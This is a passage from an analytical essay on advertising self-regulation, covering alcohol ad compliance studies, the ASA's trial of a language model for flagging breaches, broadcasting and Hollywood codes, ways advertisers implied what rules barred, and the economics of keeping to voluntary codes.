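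An ASA trial on alcohol advertising better shows what scanning can do. For the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), staff collected nearly 6,000 paid online advertisements from one month in early 2025. They gave a large language model the alcohol rules, examples from past rulings and the principles their own experts use, and asked it to flag likely breaches and explain each one. Experts then reviewed every ad it flagged and a sample of the rest.

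About 40% of the advertisements the model flagged were possible breaches, and it caught about 65% of all the advertisements with possible problems. If 240 of 6,000 advertisements had a problem, the model would flag about 390, of which 156 would be real, and miss the other 84. This would save an expert a lot of work, since they would read only 390 advertisements instead of 6,000. But if a provider blocked everything such a model flagged, without human review, most of the blocks would be mistakes. The model did best on definite rules, such as the ban on health claims, and did poorly on rules that required judgement about context.

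### Who could keep an offender off the air?

Nobody enforced the NAB's 1926 "certificate of promise", a wavelength pledge that only 150 of 536 stations returned. A station that kept its promise gave up the chance of a better frequency, while its neighbours could take one. About five new stations were starting up each week, none of which had made the pledge, and 38 stations in New York were competing for frequencies.

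The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) used its 1939 code to drive Father Charles Coughlin off the radio. Coughlin was a nationally known Catholic priest, notorious for his political and antisemitic broadcasts, who bought airtime from stations around the country. The code forbade stations to sell time for controversial opinions, and the NAB's code committee made Coughlin its first case. Stations complied, and he found it harder and harder to buy time. By mid-September 1940 he was off the air. Even the American Civil Liberties Union approved, because the stations that carried him had not given his opponents enough time to reply.

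The NAB could enforce the code against Coughlin without his agreement because he needed the stations to broadcast. A station that complied lost one customer and could sell his hour to someone else, whereas in 1926 the NAB had asked stations to risk their own survival. By 1940 the stations also held federal licences, and the chairman of the FCC had publicly approved the code. MacCarthy puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the stations' compliance, and argues that self-regulation in broadcasting depended on an underlying scheme of government regulation.

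Distribution gatekeepers can just as easily exclude people who deserve an audience. The rule that removed Coughlin would also have stopped a union or a civil rights group from buying time to argue its case. In 1945 the FCC ruled that stations should sell time for controversial views, and the NAB changed its code.

Hollywood's seal depended on gatekeepers in the same way. The largest studios owned most of the important first-run cinemas in American cities and agreed not to show films there without the seal. An independent producer who ignored Breen's letters had to find other cinemas to show the film. The studios began to give up their cinemas after losing an antitrust case in 1948. In 1953 United Artists released the comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal, and it made money.

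Gatekeepers also have their own interests. Cigarette commercials brought in about a tenth of all broadcast advertising revenue in the 1960s, and the stations that had taken one priest off the air did not voluntarily stop running them.

The ASA's recent figures fit the same pattern. Someone usually checks an advertisement before it runs in paid space on a website or social media platform, but an influencer paid to promote a product can post a video without any such check. British rules require these posts to make clear that they are advertising, and putting the word "Ad" at the start is enough, so vague drafting does not explain the failure to comply. In a report published in May 2025, the ASA examined content from 509 Instagram and TikTok accounts and found that 57% of the influencers' advertisements followed the disclosure rules, up from 35% in 2021, while 34% had no disclosure at all. According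 to ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025), 84% of the advertisements that the ASA had amended or withdrawn in the first half of 2025 were unpaid, meaning that the advertiser had not bought the space.

Publicity helps to enforce the code where no gatekeeper will. The ASA and CAP count 97% of the formal investigations from those six months as enforced. A firm that cares about its reputation usually complies after a public ruling against it. Even so, the ASA is trying to enlist gatekeepers, under a set of principles by which social media platforms and advertising intermediaries help to promote and enforce its code. It expected to formalise the arrangement in 2026.

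### What independent raters found

Alcohol advertising has attracted more independent checks than most other subjects of industry codes. In the most thorough American test, Babor and colleagues had fifteen public health professionals rate beer commercials from a decade of college basketball tournaments. Each rater first worked alone, answering 39 questions about each commercial. Most of the questions were statements, for example that the commercial showed people drinking excessively, which the rater answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About a month later, the raters rated the same commercials again after being shown their own earlier answers and the group's averages. This procedure, called the Delphi method, brings experts closer to agreement without a meeting that one person can dominate, but it may also move people with unusual opinions towards the average.

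The share of commercials that broke the 1997 code ranged from 48% to 74%, depending on how the researchers combined the raters' answers. They got 74% by counting a rule as broken when at least eight raters saw a breach of it, even if they objected to different things. The figure was 70% when a majority had to agree on the same item, and 48% when the raters' average answer had to fall in the third of the scale that indicated a breach. Leaving out the much-disputed ban on showing the act of drinking, along with some rules about the trade's own concerns, lowered the range to 35% to 64%.

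The researchers also scored the same commercials against the brewers' 2006 code, which no longer contained the ban on drinking. The violation rate was 11 to 18 percentage points lower. Removing the ban was reasonable, since raters could not apply it consistently, but the drop shows that an industry that writes its own rules can improve its compliance rate by changing them. A compliance rate therefore means little without the text of the rules.

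The scoring method made little difference for the code's rule against scenes of excessive, irresponsible or illegal drinking, which 13% of the commercials broke under all three methods. By one of the methods, brewers ran commercials with violations an average of 6.7 times per tournament year, compared with 4.9 times for the others.

The British study by Lloyd and colleagues produced an even higher figure. Fifty experts each watched seven television commercials, and they saw a breach of at least one rule in 83% of the 350 assessments. In the earlier study of the same commercials, 75% of members of the public, recruited at a railway station, saw a breach. The experts saw breaches most often in a Captain Morgan rum commercial (94%) and least often in one that gave a cocktail recipe for the liqueur Disaronno (60%). All seven commercials had been on ITV or Channel 4 in February 2013, so they had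 presumably passed review before broadcast.

These percentages are for "at least one breach", a result that becomes more likely as the questionnaire gets longer. Each viewer answered 36 questions about each commercial, and agreeing with one statement was enough to count as a breach. If viewers agreed with each statement at random 3% of the time, independently of the others, about two-thirds of them would report at least one breach. Random agreement can't explain the whole result, because more than half of the experts' assessments found a breach of the particular rules on popularity and on changing mood.

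Noel and colleagues reviewed 19 studies that had tested alcohol advertising against a specific code. All 19 found violations. Fifteen concluded that self-regulation was ineffective, and none concluded that it worked. Five studies reported violation rates of 100%, but their researchers had picked advertisements they already suspected of violations. In the studies that sampled more fairly, violation rates ranged from 12% to 86% for television and from 0% to 52% for magazines.

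The review has weaknesses that favour its conclusion. Noel or Babor co-wrote five of the 19 studies. The review also covered 44 papers on advertising content, including some that did not refer to a code. Only a quarter of the 44 used a validated rating method, and only about a fifth used enough raters. But two studies that tested American magazine advertisements against the beer and spirits codes found violation rates of about 2% and 4%. This suggests that health researchers do not find breaches wherever they look. The rates may be low because a magazine advertisement often shows little more than a bottle and a slogan, while a commercial has thirty seconds to tell a story about people drinking.

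*Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, a later systematic review, covers five studies that compared alcohol brands' online content with the industry's codes. In one of them, Noel and Babor looked at only 50 Facebook advertisements, all for Budweiser or Bud Light and all from around the 2015 Super Bowl, and found that 82% broke at least one guideline.

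### Why the figures disagree

In the *Pulse Report*, the ASA estimated that 96% of online alcohol advertisements very likely complied with its code, about 2% very likely did not, and another 2% were borderline. These figures and the health researchers' figures can't both reflect the general rate at which alcohol advertisers break their codes.

| Source | What was compared with the rules | Who judged | Result |
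|---|---|---|---|
| Babor and colleagues | 289 US beer commercials, all content rules | Public health professionals | 35–74% in breach |
| Lloyd and colleagues | 7 UK television commercials, 15 content rules | Marketing and health experts | Breach seen in 83% of assessments |
| ASA | Nearly 6,000 UK online advertisements, alcohol rules | AI, then ASA staff | 2% in breach, 2% borderline |
| Federal Trade Commission figure, cited by Noel and colleagues | US online alcohol advertisements, age of audience only | Not stated in the review | 0.5% in breach |

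Part of the gap comes from who does the judging. Babor and colleagues describe a 2002 Australian study by Jones and Donovan in which different groups judged the same nine advertisements. Marketing experts found a breach in seven, a majority of advertising students found one in all nine, and the industry's complaints board had found none. The samples were small, but since everyone judged the same advertisements, the difference must lie in the judges or in how they read the rules.

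The judges who work for the regulatory bodies seem to be unusually lenient. Some of the stricter judges are public health campaigners, but others are not. In the British study, the health experts were stricter than the marketing experts on all seven commercials, but the marketing experts did not differ significantly from the general public. Lloyd and colleagues also cite an American study in which members of vulnerable groups found more violations per advertisement than the experts did (20.5 against 17.8).

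The treatment of implied content probably matters more. The ASA put advertisements that hinted at social or sexual success in its borderline group, because their language was often ambiguous enough to stay just within the rules. One of its examples promises "the night of your life" and shows flying underwear and a cartoon animal. The ASA's experts thought an advertisement like this would need further investigation. Most of Lloyd's raters would surely have called it a breach, with some justification, since the British rules forbid advertisers to imply social or sexual success. An American study of televised sport in the review by Noel and colleagues drew this distinction directly, and found that up to 75% of the alcohol commercials defeated the intended purpose of the rules on depicting alcohol. The next section describes how advertisers did this.

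Different reviewers report more similar breach rates when a rule depends less on what an advertisement implies. The ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) used age-prediction software to find advertisements showing people who might be under 30. Staff then judged whether anyone in a significant role was, or seemed to be, under 25. Among alcohol advertisements that showed faces, 2.5% were clear breaches and 10.8% were possible ones. The American raters found that 3% to 5% of beer commercials broke a similar rule about looking over 21. The comparison is rough because the ASA deliberately chose brands with links to youth culture and advertisers with a record of breaches, which should have raised its figure. Still, the health professionals' and the regulator's figures on age differed by a few percentage points, compared with tens of points for the codes as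 a whole.

The samples differ too. The ASA's 6,000 advertisements included search results and promotions for pubs and events, and many of them can't have had room for a story. Babor's were all television commercials from sports broadcasts, where brewers tend to run their most ambitious ads. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if the same judges rated both samples. But the difference in samples can't explain the whole gap, because the American raters found that 13% of commercials broke the rule on irresponsible drinking alone, while the ASA found about 2% in clear breach of any alcohol rule.

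The highest compliance figures cover only the placement of advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair advertising, found that 99.5% of online alcohol advertisements in the first half of 2011 met the industry's placement limit, which then allowed up to 30% of the audience to be under the legal drinking age. An advertisement can meet that limit and still break every content rule in the code. Noel and colleagues found that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had risen even as compliance improved. Audience limits also depend on someone having measured the audience. According to *Alcohol Advertising and Promotion* (Jernigan and O'Hara, 2004), the FTC estimated in 1999 that alcohol companies spent two to three times as much on sponsorship, product placement, branded goods and other promotions as on television, radio, print and outdoor advertising.

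Some figures that look like compliance rates measure only whether companies obeyed rulings. Signatories to the Australian alcohol code claim a 27-year record of full compliance. In 2025 the code's panel ruled on 103 complaints and ordered 52 advertisements or packages off the market. The record presumably means that signatories comply with the panel's withdrawal orders, which is an achievement, but it doesn't show how many of their advertisements broke the code.

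### The industry's reply

The brewers answer that their critics overlook how much checking is done. Saunders, the Beer Institute's counsel, writes that members check the age of an audience before buying advertising, audit the figures afterwards and adjust their plans. Anyone may complain about an advertisement, and a Code Compliance Review Board, which she describes as an independent third party, decides whether it broke the code.

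In 1999, when alcohol companies still largely judged complaints about themselves or one another, the FTC recommended that they set up outside boards with the authority to handle complaints from the public and from competitors. The brewers later created one. The dispute is now about how independent such a board can be when the industry chooses and pays its members. Babor and colleagues complained in 2013 that industry appointees without public health experience often dominated these boards, which had no standard procedure and reviewed only advertisements that someone had complained about. *Harmful Marketing*, a public health article, says that the American alcohol codes have no independent oversight, monitoring or enforcement. This is too strong about complaints, if the brewers' board works as Saunders describes. It seems fair about monitoring, since the audits she mentions are the member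 companies' own and check the audience's age, not what the advertisements show.

The industry's defenders have a better argument about cost and reach. ABAC's *Annual Report 2025*, from the body that runs the Australian code, points out that the scheme costs taxpayers nothing. The 665 companies that have signed up account for 88% of what alcohol producers there spend on media. A government that replaced such a scheme would have to pay for the reviewers and would still have to decide when an advertisement implies that beer makes people popular. Noel and colleagues propose that panels of health professionals and members of vulnerable groups approve every advertisement before release. Such panels would catch far more breaches than complaints do, but if their members judged as Lloyd's experts did, they would also reject many advertisements that the industry's own boards consider lawful and harmless.

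A brewer could also argue that breaking a code does not necessarily cause harm. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, looked for evidence on whether self-regulation of marketing affects how much people drink. It found two relevant reviews, both at high risk of bias. One found no evidence either way. The other concluded that self-regulation failed to prevent marketing that can affect young people, but it relied on a single study that did not support this conclusion.

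## How did advertisers and film-makers suggest what they could not show?

### The missing sip

People in American beer commercials open bottles, pour, clink glasses and laugh, but since the mid-1950s hardly any have drunk the beer. The Takeout's *The Reason You Never See People Drinking In Beer Commercials* attributes this to a rule made by the NAB, while Tasting Table's *The Reason No One Actually Drinks In Beer Commercials* attributes it to one made by the brewers. Both once had such a rule, but neither has one now.

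The practice began as a habit while the industry was worried about Congress. In early 1956 broadcasters and brewers saw "grave danger" that the House of Representatives would ban beer advertising from radio and television, according to Broadcasting Telecasting (1956). That year Harold Fellows, the president of the broadcasters' association, testified against a bill on alcohol advertising. As evidence of restraint, he said that commercials rarely if ever showed anyone tasting beer, and Broadcasting Telecasting reported him saying that this change had come about in the previous two years.

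The written rule came almost a decade later. In the autumn of 1964 a beer commercial showed a brawny hand crushing a can. FCC member Robert E. Lee saw nothing wrong with it, but he told Sponsor (1964) that he understood the code staff of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) had concerns about it. Sponsor also reported that the NAB's Code Review Board discussed on-camera drinking around the same time. The result was Interpretation No. 4 of the Television Code, dated 4 March 1965. The code already accepted beer and wine advertising only "in the best of good taste and discretion", and according to the interpretation this meant that commercials must avoid "any representation of on-camera drinking". The NAB was still printing the same words in 1976.

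The NAB's rule lapsed with its code in the early 1980s, and the brewers dropped their own ban in 2006. Since at least 2015 the Beer Institute has allowed its members to show people consuming beer "where permitted by media standards", which leaves the decision to whoever sells the airtime. Fox's *Advertising Guidelines* (2024) do not permit it. FX's *Advertising Standards and Guidelines* (2024) generally exclude "visual representations or sound effects of drinking", including the sound of someone drinking off camera. Comcast's *Advertising Content Restrictions and Screening Guidelines* (2025) allow images of minimal drinking. A brewer that wants to run one commercial everywhere therefore has to satisfy the strictest channel, as the Beer Institute's spokeswoman explained to Greenberg (2014) in *Neil Patrick Harris Heineken ad*.

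Viewers don't seem to notice that no one drinks in beer commercials. Greenberg, a professional fact-checker, had watched plenty of them and had always assumed that someone did. Many of the health professionals who rated basketball commercials counted an open bottle as drinking. In 2014 Heineken based a campaign on the rule against on-screen drinking. The actor Neil Patrick Harris raises a bottle of Heineken Light, finds the cap still on, and cannot understand why the director won't let him drink.

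Whether advertisers defeated the rule depends on its purpose. According to Time's *Showing It Like It Isn't*, the broadcasters' reason for the rule was fear that racy commercials would bring charges of offending community standards. Fellows's testimony suggests they also wanted something to show Congress. For both purposes, the sip mattered mainly because critics could point to it, so leaving it out worked. In 2014 the Beer Institute's spokeswoman still said that brewers would not want to jeopardize self-regulation. But if anyone hoped the rule would make beer less appealing, it did almost nothing, because a beach party with open bottles looks just as fun when nobody is shown drinking.

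### Underwear without anyone in it

Makers of girdles and bras had a harder problem, because these products only make sense on a body. In the early 1950s most American networks refused to show either on a live model. Stockton Helffrich, who ran NBC's review of programmes and commercials, told Sponsor (1953) that viewers had objected to seeing women's thighs.

Girdle advertisers found substitutes for a live model. A Flexees commercial borrowed a trick from the *Topper* ghost comedies, making the model's body fade out until only the girdle and her jewellery remained. Even then, it used stills instead of a moving figure. On ABC, a presenter could hold up the girdle and point out its advantages. On CBS, Playtex opened a women's programme with the title over a photograph of a girl leaping in one of its girdles, but kept live models out of the commercial itself. The makers of the Sarong girdle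 used trick photography to get their demonstration past several networks.

From January to July 1951, ABC also ran a Maidenform commercial with a live model in a bra, on Saturdays at lunchtime. She did not walk about, and the tone was subdued. Sponsor reported good results and favourable reactions. This is one advertiser's experience on one network, but it suggests that a ban on all live models was broader than viewers required.

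The ban still spread. Helffrich later directed the NAB's code staff, whose rules on bras were stricter than anything the networks had described in 1953. A live model had to be fully clothed, and a mannequin had to be headless or armless, "preferably both", in Time's words. Presumably the reviewers thought a dummy with a head looked too much like a woman. Advertisers therefore showed bras floating in the air or on see-through torsos. Edward Meyer, chairman of Grey Advertising, said a whole generation of children had grown up thinking that a woman who takes off her blouse "turns into a manikin".

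The rule was meant to keep half-dressed women off television screens in the home, and substitutes such as the floating bra did that. Advertisers were therefore obeying it in substance as well as in form, even though the results looked silly and viewers all knew where a bra is worn.

The networks gave up their ban on women modeling bras in 1987, when a Playtex ad showed women in its Cross Your Heart bra for a few seconds as they changed for the evening. Network executives told the Los Angeles Times that public taste had changed (*Women Will Model Bras in TV Ads as Decades-Old Taboo Falls*), while advertising consultants pointed to falling network revenue, and both explanations were probably true.

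That same spring all three networks rejected a commercial for the Revlon perfume Intimate, in which everyone stayed clothed. A man runs ice from a woman's chin down to the top of her strapless dress while she pulls his hand lower. According to the Los Angeles Times' *TV & Video* (1987), ABC and CBS accepted a version in which she moves his hand back up towards her neck. NBC rejected that too, and some local stations ran the original. A network would show a woman in her bra because the bra commercial was about fit, but the perfume commercial was about sex. Once the networks were judging what a commercial suggested instead of what people wore in it, they could no longer agree on whether the same commercial was acceptable.

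### Purple silk and a single word

A British code barred cigarette makers from linking smoking with health, glamour or social and sexual success, and they had to submit their advertisements for clearance. In the early 1980s Gallaher, which made Silk Cut, and its agency Saatchi & Saatchi found a way to advertise the brand without making any of these links. Their first poster showed a length of purple silk with a slash in it. Purple was the brand's colour, and the cut silk represented its name. Later posters also used purple and cutting or silk, including one with a purple shower curtain that recalled the film *Psycho*. The posters showed no smoker and usually no packet or name. A newcomer could recognise them as cigarette advertisements mainly by the government health warning at the bottom.

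People saw different things in the silk. In David Lodge's novel *Nice Work* (1988), a literature lecturer explains to an engineering manager that the cloth stands for a woman's body and the slit for her sex. He tells her she must have a twisted mind. A reviewer at the clearance office would have had to side with one of them, and a rejection based on the lecturer's reading would have been hard to defend to the advertiser. The code's rules on content were mostly about people, including their age, job and love life, and those rules didn't apply to a picture of cloth.

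The strict code may have helped the campaign. If Gallaher had been free to show an attractive couple smoking on a yacht, it might have done so, and its posters would have looked like every other cigarette advertisement. Instead, it gave viewers a puzzle they could enjoy solving. The posters ran until Parliament banned most tobacco advertising in 2003.

Carlsberg used a simpler kind of association at the 2016 European football championship, which it sponsored. France, the host country, bans alcohol advertising on television and alcohol sponsorship, so the boards around the pitch left out the brewer's name. They carried the word "Probably", and sometimes "the best in the world", in white on green and in Carlsberg's own lettering. Viewers had to fill in the missing words from the slogan "Probably the best lager in the world", which British audiences had been hearing since the 1970s.

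Public health researchers call this alibi marketing, in which a company uses a recognisable part of its branding where it cannot use its name. It works only for brands that have already spent heavily on being recognised. A new brewer couldn't have sold beer by putting "Probably" on a board, so a ban that covers only the name favours the companies that were largest when it took effect.

French lawmakers had anticipated something of the kind, and the law also forbids indirect advertising, including the use of an emblem or other distinctive sign that calls an alcoholic drink to mind. The boards look hard to defend under that wording, yet they stayed up through the tournament. The law was drafted well enough, but someone would have had to challenge the sponsor during a month-long event, and any court ruling would probably have come after the final.

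### Soda, music and other stand-ins

Indian television channels are not allowed to carry liquor advertisements, so liquor companies advertise other products under the same brand names. Bagpiper and McDowell's, both known for whisky, have advertised soda. Imperial Blue, another whisky, advertised music CDs in a long series of comic commercials with the slogan "Men will be men", which has no obvious connection to music. People in India call these surrogate advertisements, and most adult viewers probably understand that they promote liquor.

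The Advertising Standards Council of India, the industry's own regulator, responded by requiring that the advertised product be genuine. Shops had to stock it, it had to have real sales, and the advertising budget had to be in some proportion to them. This stops a company from inventing a soda that nobody can buy, but the ban is meant to limit the promotion of whisky. A large distiller can afford to sell some real soda, and the commercial then promotes the whisky just as well as before. In 2022 the government's consumer protection authority prohibited surrogate advertising, but its guidelines still let a company use a shared brand name if nothing else about the advertisement is objectionable, which is left to a reviewer's judgment.

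American broadcasters had a one-sentence rule against using an acceptable product to publicise an unacceptable brand. It was in the text of the Television Code that Broadcasting Telecasting (1951) printed before the code took effect, and it was still in the code in 1976. The rule has the opposite weakness to India's test of genuineness. If a distiller's ginger ale is a genuine product with its own customers, the distiller can hardly advertise it without using its brand name, so the station has to decide what the copy is "devoted to".

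FX's reviewers now avoid judging an advertiser's motive. They may restrict a commercial to the same hours as liquor ads if it promotes a non-alcoholic product that carries the name of a hard liquor or a distiller, or if it promotes something else using props or language that people associate mainly with spirits. BCAP, the committee that writes the British broadcast code, similarly applies its alcohol rules in full to soft drinks advertised as mixers. Under such rules, advertisers gain little by disguising alcohol ads as ads for ginger ale, and an honest ginger ale maker loses some airtime but can still advertise.

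### Scenes for two audiences

The advertisers in the examples so far wanted every viewer to understand, but Hollywood film-makers often wanted only some viewers to. They sold the same version of a film to adults and children, in big cities and small towns, and before 1968 the Production Code had no age ratings to keep anyone out.

The historians Ruth Vasey and Richard Maltby describe how the studios' own reviewers helped film-makers suggest what they could not show. Jason Joy, who read scripts for the studios' trade association before Joseph Breen took over, wanted film-makers to develop a way of telling stories that let sophisticated viewers draw conclusions while inexperienced ones noticed nothing. Vasey calls the principle deniability. If a clergyman complained about what two characters had been doing behind a closed door, the studio could reply that the film showed only a door and that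 he had imagined the rest.

Maltby's best-known example is a few seconds of *Casablanca* (1942). Ilsa, who is married, comes to Rick's rooms at night to get the papers her husband needs to escape. She threatens Rick with a gun, breaks down and tells him that she still loves him, and they kiss. The picture dissolves to the airport tower for about three and a half seconds, then back to Rick, who stands at the window with a cigarette and asks her to go on with her story. The cigarette and the dissolve at the moment of the kiss suggest that they slept together. But the conversation continues as if only a moment had passed, both are fully dressed, and there is no bed in sight. According to Maltby, the film supports both readings thoroughly enough for viewers to argue about them indefinitely.

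The ambiguity that Maltby admires is partly the work of Breen's office. Its staff read the script, saw a suggestion of an affair and wrote to the studio. They proposed replacing a fade-out, which audiences took to mean that a good deal of time had passed, with a dissolve, and shooting the next scene without any sign of a bed or a couch. The reviewers kept the implication but made it subtle enough that only viewers who wanted to see it would.

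Joy's plan had an obvious weakness because it depended on a guess about what children understood, and some twelve-year-olds are sophisticated viewers. It was also less comfortable on television, where a child who missed the joke could ask the adults why they were laughing.

The television broadcasters therefore targeted the joke itself. They forbade smut that only part of the audience would understand, and Time reported that their first code also ruled out jokes about travelling salesmen and farmers' daughters. Such jokes need no indecent words, because the audience recognises the set-up and expects a sexual ending. Banning particular characters is crude but easy to apply, though comedians can evade the ban by using different ones. By 1976 the broadcasters had dropped the wording about part of the audience. They now declared obscene, indecent or profane matter unacceptable "as proscribed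 by law", which left double meanings mostly to each network's judgement.

### When is a suggestion a circumvention?

The researchers who rated alcohol commercials generally counted a clear hint as a breach, and they were right to do so under codes that forbid advertisers to "imply" things. Judging by the *Casablanca* letter, though, a successful implication is not always a failure of the rules, because Breen's staff had helped to design the scene. They wanted the explicit act off the screen but could accept what adults imagined.

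A better test is whether the harm that the rule is meant to prevent would still happen if the audience understood the suggestion completely. If it would, the maker has circumvented the rule, however little the picture shows. If it wouldn't, the suggestion is acceptable.

Some harms come from seeing the thing itself, and suggesting it instead can avoid them. A family watching television together may be embarrassed by a naked body but not by a closed bedroom door, even if everyone understands what it implies. A safe-cracking scene that cuts from the drill to the open safe tells viewers that a burglary took place without teaching them how to commit one. Other harms come from what the viewer ends up believing or wanting. Clearcast says the British rule on immoderate drinking is there "to prevent viewers thinking that immoderate consumption of alcohol is acceptable". A viewer can pick up that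 idea from a table covered in empty glasses as easily as from a man emptying them.

| Case | Probable purpose of the rule | Does the harm follow if viewers understand? |
|---|---|---|
| Beer without a sip | Avoid offence and a ban by Congress | No |
| Bra on a headless torso | Keep half-dressed women off the screen | No |
| Silk Cut's purple silk | Keep glamour away from cigarettes | Yes |
| Carlsberg's "Probably" | Keep beer brands out of televised sport | Yes |
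| Soda with a whisky's name | Stop promotion of the whisky | Yes |
| The dissolve in *Casablanca* | Protect children, and avoid approving of adultery | Not for children, arguably for adults |

The test can be hard to apply because rule-makers seldom publish their purposes, and they may have several or may not want to disclose the real one. A beer advertisement that leaves out the sip passes if the rule was meant to placate Congress and fails if it was meant to reduce drinking. A critic and a brewer can therefore apply the same test and disagree. But their disagreement will be about the rule's purpose, which is more useful to argue about than whether an open bottle counts as "drinking". *Casablanca* raises a different problem, because two viewers may understand the story differently, and the reviewer has to decide which of them the rule is meant to protect.

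A picture can also hurt the person it shows. Some rules, such as those on suggestive AI images of real people, protect that person, who may be harmed even if no viewer is shocked or misled.

The test identifies circumvention, but it doesn't establish whether circumvention is wrong. Hollywood banned any hint of homosexuality to keep audiences from thinking about gay people at all. When John Huston filmed *The Maltese Falcon* in 1941, Breen's office objected to making Joel Cairo recognisably gay. Huston kept Cairo's gardenia-scented calling card, his cane and his fussy manners, and many viewers concluded that Cairo was gay. This was circumvention, because it produced the effect the rule was written to prevent. But the rule was bad, and getting round it made the film better.

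### Rules that reach the suggestion

A rule against showing a dangerous act has little effect where custom keeps part of the act off screen. The American spirits code, as quoted in Advertising Law Updates' *Planning on Showing Drinking and Driving (a Golf Cart)?*, prohibits advertising that shows people drinking during certain activities or just before them. A commercial in which nobody drinks can't easily break that rule. It can show a cooler, a motorboat and cheerful people, and leave the viewer to infer the order of events.

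British rule-makers closed this gap in October 2005, when public concern about binge drinking was high. According to the ASA's advice to advertisers, the rules for non-broadcast alcohol advertisements now state that they apply whether or not the advertisement shows the product or anyone drinking it. The ASA has also used its rules against advertisements that were suggestive only in their wording. In 2011 it ruled against a wine bar company that had invited office workers to forget boring team meetings and enjoy a glass of Beaujolais Nouveau with a full English breakfast, promising that their meeting minutes would reach a whole new level. The ASA objected to the suggestion that it was acceptable to drink at work meetings and early in the day.

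This breadth leaves advertisers uncertain. The advice service warns them that it is sometimes hard to predict how the ASA will rule on a particular alcohol advertisement, so its advice tends to be cautious. An advertiser who follows it will probably leave out some things that the ASA would have allowed.

In the United States the clearest ruling of this kind concerned a Coors Light commercial in 2003. Coors had joined a programme that let the Council of Better Business Bureaus, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints, decide whether companies were meeting their own advertising standards. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Dancing on A Toilet Prohibited Now?* (2003) describes the commercial, which shows men and women enjoying themselves at parties but nobody drinking or driving. A man pushes another at speed in a shopping cart, women dance on toilets, and some men eat a very large plate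 of chicken wings. Questions such as "why do we act like fools" appear between the scenes, and the answer is "because we can".

The council found that the Coors commercial implicitly encouraged excessive drinking, because it promoted indulgence and a lack of control. It considered the link between overeating and drinking too much beer "too strong to be overlooked". It also thought the shopping cart and the toilets were plainly risky, especially after a few drinks. Coors agreed to stop running it.

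Most of this ruling is sound if judged by the harm. Coors had promised to advertise responsibly, but by asking why people act like fools and answering "because we can", it recommended the state of mind that comes with drinking too much. The commercial shows no one drinking, but no viewer would suppose that the dancers were sober. The chicken wings are a weaker ground. If a large meal implies drunkenness, a brewer could hardly set a commercial at a barbecue, and Coors's agency could not have known from a promise of responsibility that it should avoid showing one. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that advises advertisers, observed that network clearance used to be the only serious hurdle for a commercial like this.

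The council could rule on what the commercial suggested because Coors had made a broad promise about its own conduct and had agreed in advance to let an outsider interpret it. The council also had only one commercial to judge. A regulator that has to apply the same judgement to thousands of advertisements, with legal consequences, has more reason to want a rule that is clear to advertisers.

### The burger and the logo

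Since 5 January 2026, British law has banned advertisements for "less healthy" food and drink on television between 5.30am and 9pm, and paid advertisements for them online at any hour. A product counts as less healthy if it is in a listed category, such as crisps, pizza or soft drinks with added sugar, and also scores badly on an official formula that weighs sugar, salt, saturated fat and calories against contents such as fibre and fruit. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt. The Advertising Standards Authority applies the restrictions day to day, with Ofcom as the backstop regulator.

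An advertisement falls under the ban only if the product is identifiable, meaning that people in the UK could reasonably be expected to recognise the advertisement as being for that product. The wording does not mention pictures, and on a natural reading Parliament's rule depends on what viewers understand. A silhouette, a jingle or the sound of a particular wrapper might therefore be enough, if people know it well.

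In early 2025 the ASA indicated that the restrictions might apply to an advertisement even if it neither named nor showed a less healthy product. Food companies and broadcasters protested that ministers had promised to leave brand advertising alone. The government postponed the restrictions from October 2025 to January 2026 and used the time to write an explicit exemption for brand advertising.

Under the exemption, a company may promote its brand as long as the advertisement does not name or depict a specific less healthy product. A burger chain can show its logo, its staff, its colours and a happy family at one of its tables, but not a double cheeseburger. A reviewer can check most of this by looking at the advertisement. The company can plan a campaign without guessing which products viewers will think of. It can also use its own name when advertising its salads or charity work.

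The exemption also permits roughly what Carlsberg did with a single word. The restrictions are meant to reduce childhood obesity, so it matters whether children who see only the brand go on to eat more. Emma Boyland and colleagues at the University of Liverpool tested this with children aged 7 to 15. After five minutes of advertising for unhealthy food, the children ate about 130 calories more over the day than after non-food advertising, and advertisements that showed only the brand had as much effect as those that showed the product. This is one experiment on a short-term effect, and children at home may compensate by eating less the next day. But if the result holds in ordinary life, a company can comply fully with the new law and its advertising will lose little of its effect.

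## When did codes give way to law, and when did they hold?

Parliament wrote Britain's new food advertising rules itself, and lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic replaced the tobacco codes. Other codes ended in different ways. An antitrust suit ended the American Television Code, and Hollywood's code took about fifteen years to lose its influence. Some codes have lasted, and one limit on advertising to children worked well enough that the regulator decided not to write its own. Looking at how much a code benefits the companies that sign it helps explain these differences.

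### Why would a company keep to a code?

The political scientists Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), they found that the threat of legislation, the "shadow" of the title, was a major reason companies made these commitments. By adopting a code, companies accept a small, certain burden to reduce the risk of a large one imposed by law.

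Suppose ten equal firms face a law that would cost each of them 10. With no code, the chance of the law is 0.5. The firms can write a code that costs each of them 2 to follow, and if all ten follow it, the chance falls to 0.2. Each firm's expected loss from the law then drops from 5 to 2, a saving of 3, which is more than the 2 it spends on the code.

But a firm does even better if it ignores the code while the other nine follow it. If each firm accounts for a tenth of the drop in risk, one defector raises the chance of the law passing by only 0.03. Ignoring the code therefore saves the firm 2 and adds 0.3 to its expected cost from the law.

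| Situation | Chance of the law | Expected cost of the law | Cost of the code | Total for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody complies | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All ten comply | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nine comply: each complier | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nine comply: the defector | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |

A firm gains a net 1.7 by defecting, so it will comply only if it expects to lose more than 1.7 from a sanction. If the industry catches only half of all offenders, the sanction has to exceed 3.4. If a firm can escape the sanction by resigning, the sanction won't deter it.

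The code can survive some cheating. If seven firms comply, each of them loses 4.9 in total, slightly less than the 5 it would lose with no code. If only six comply, they would be better off abandoning the code.

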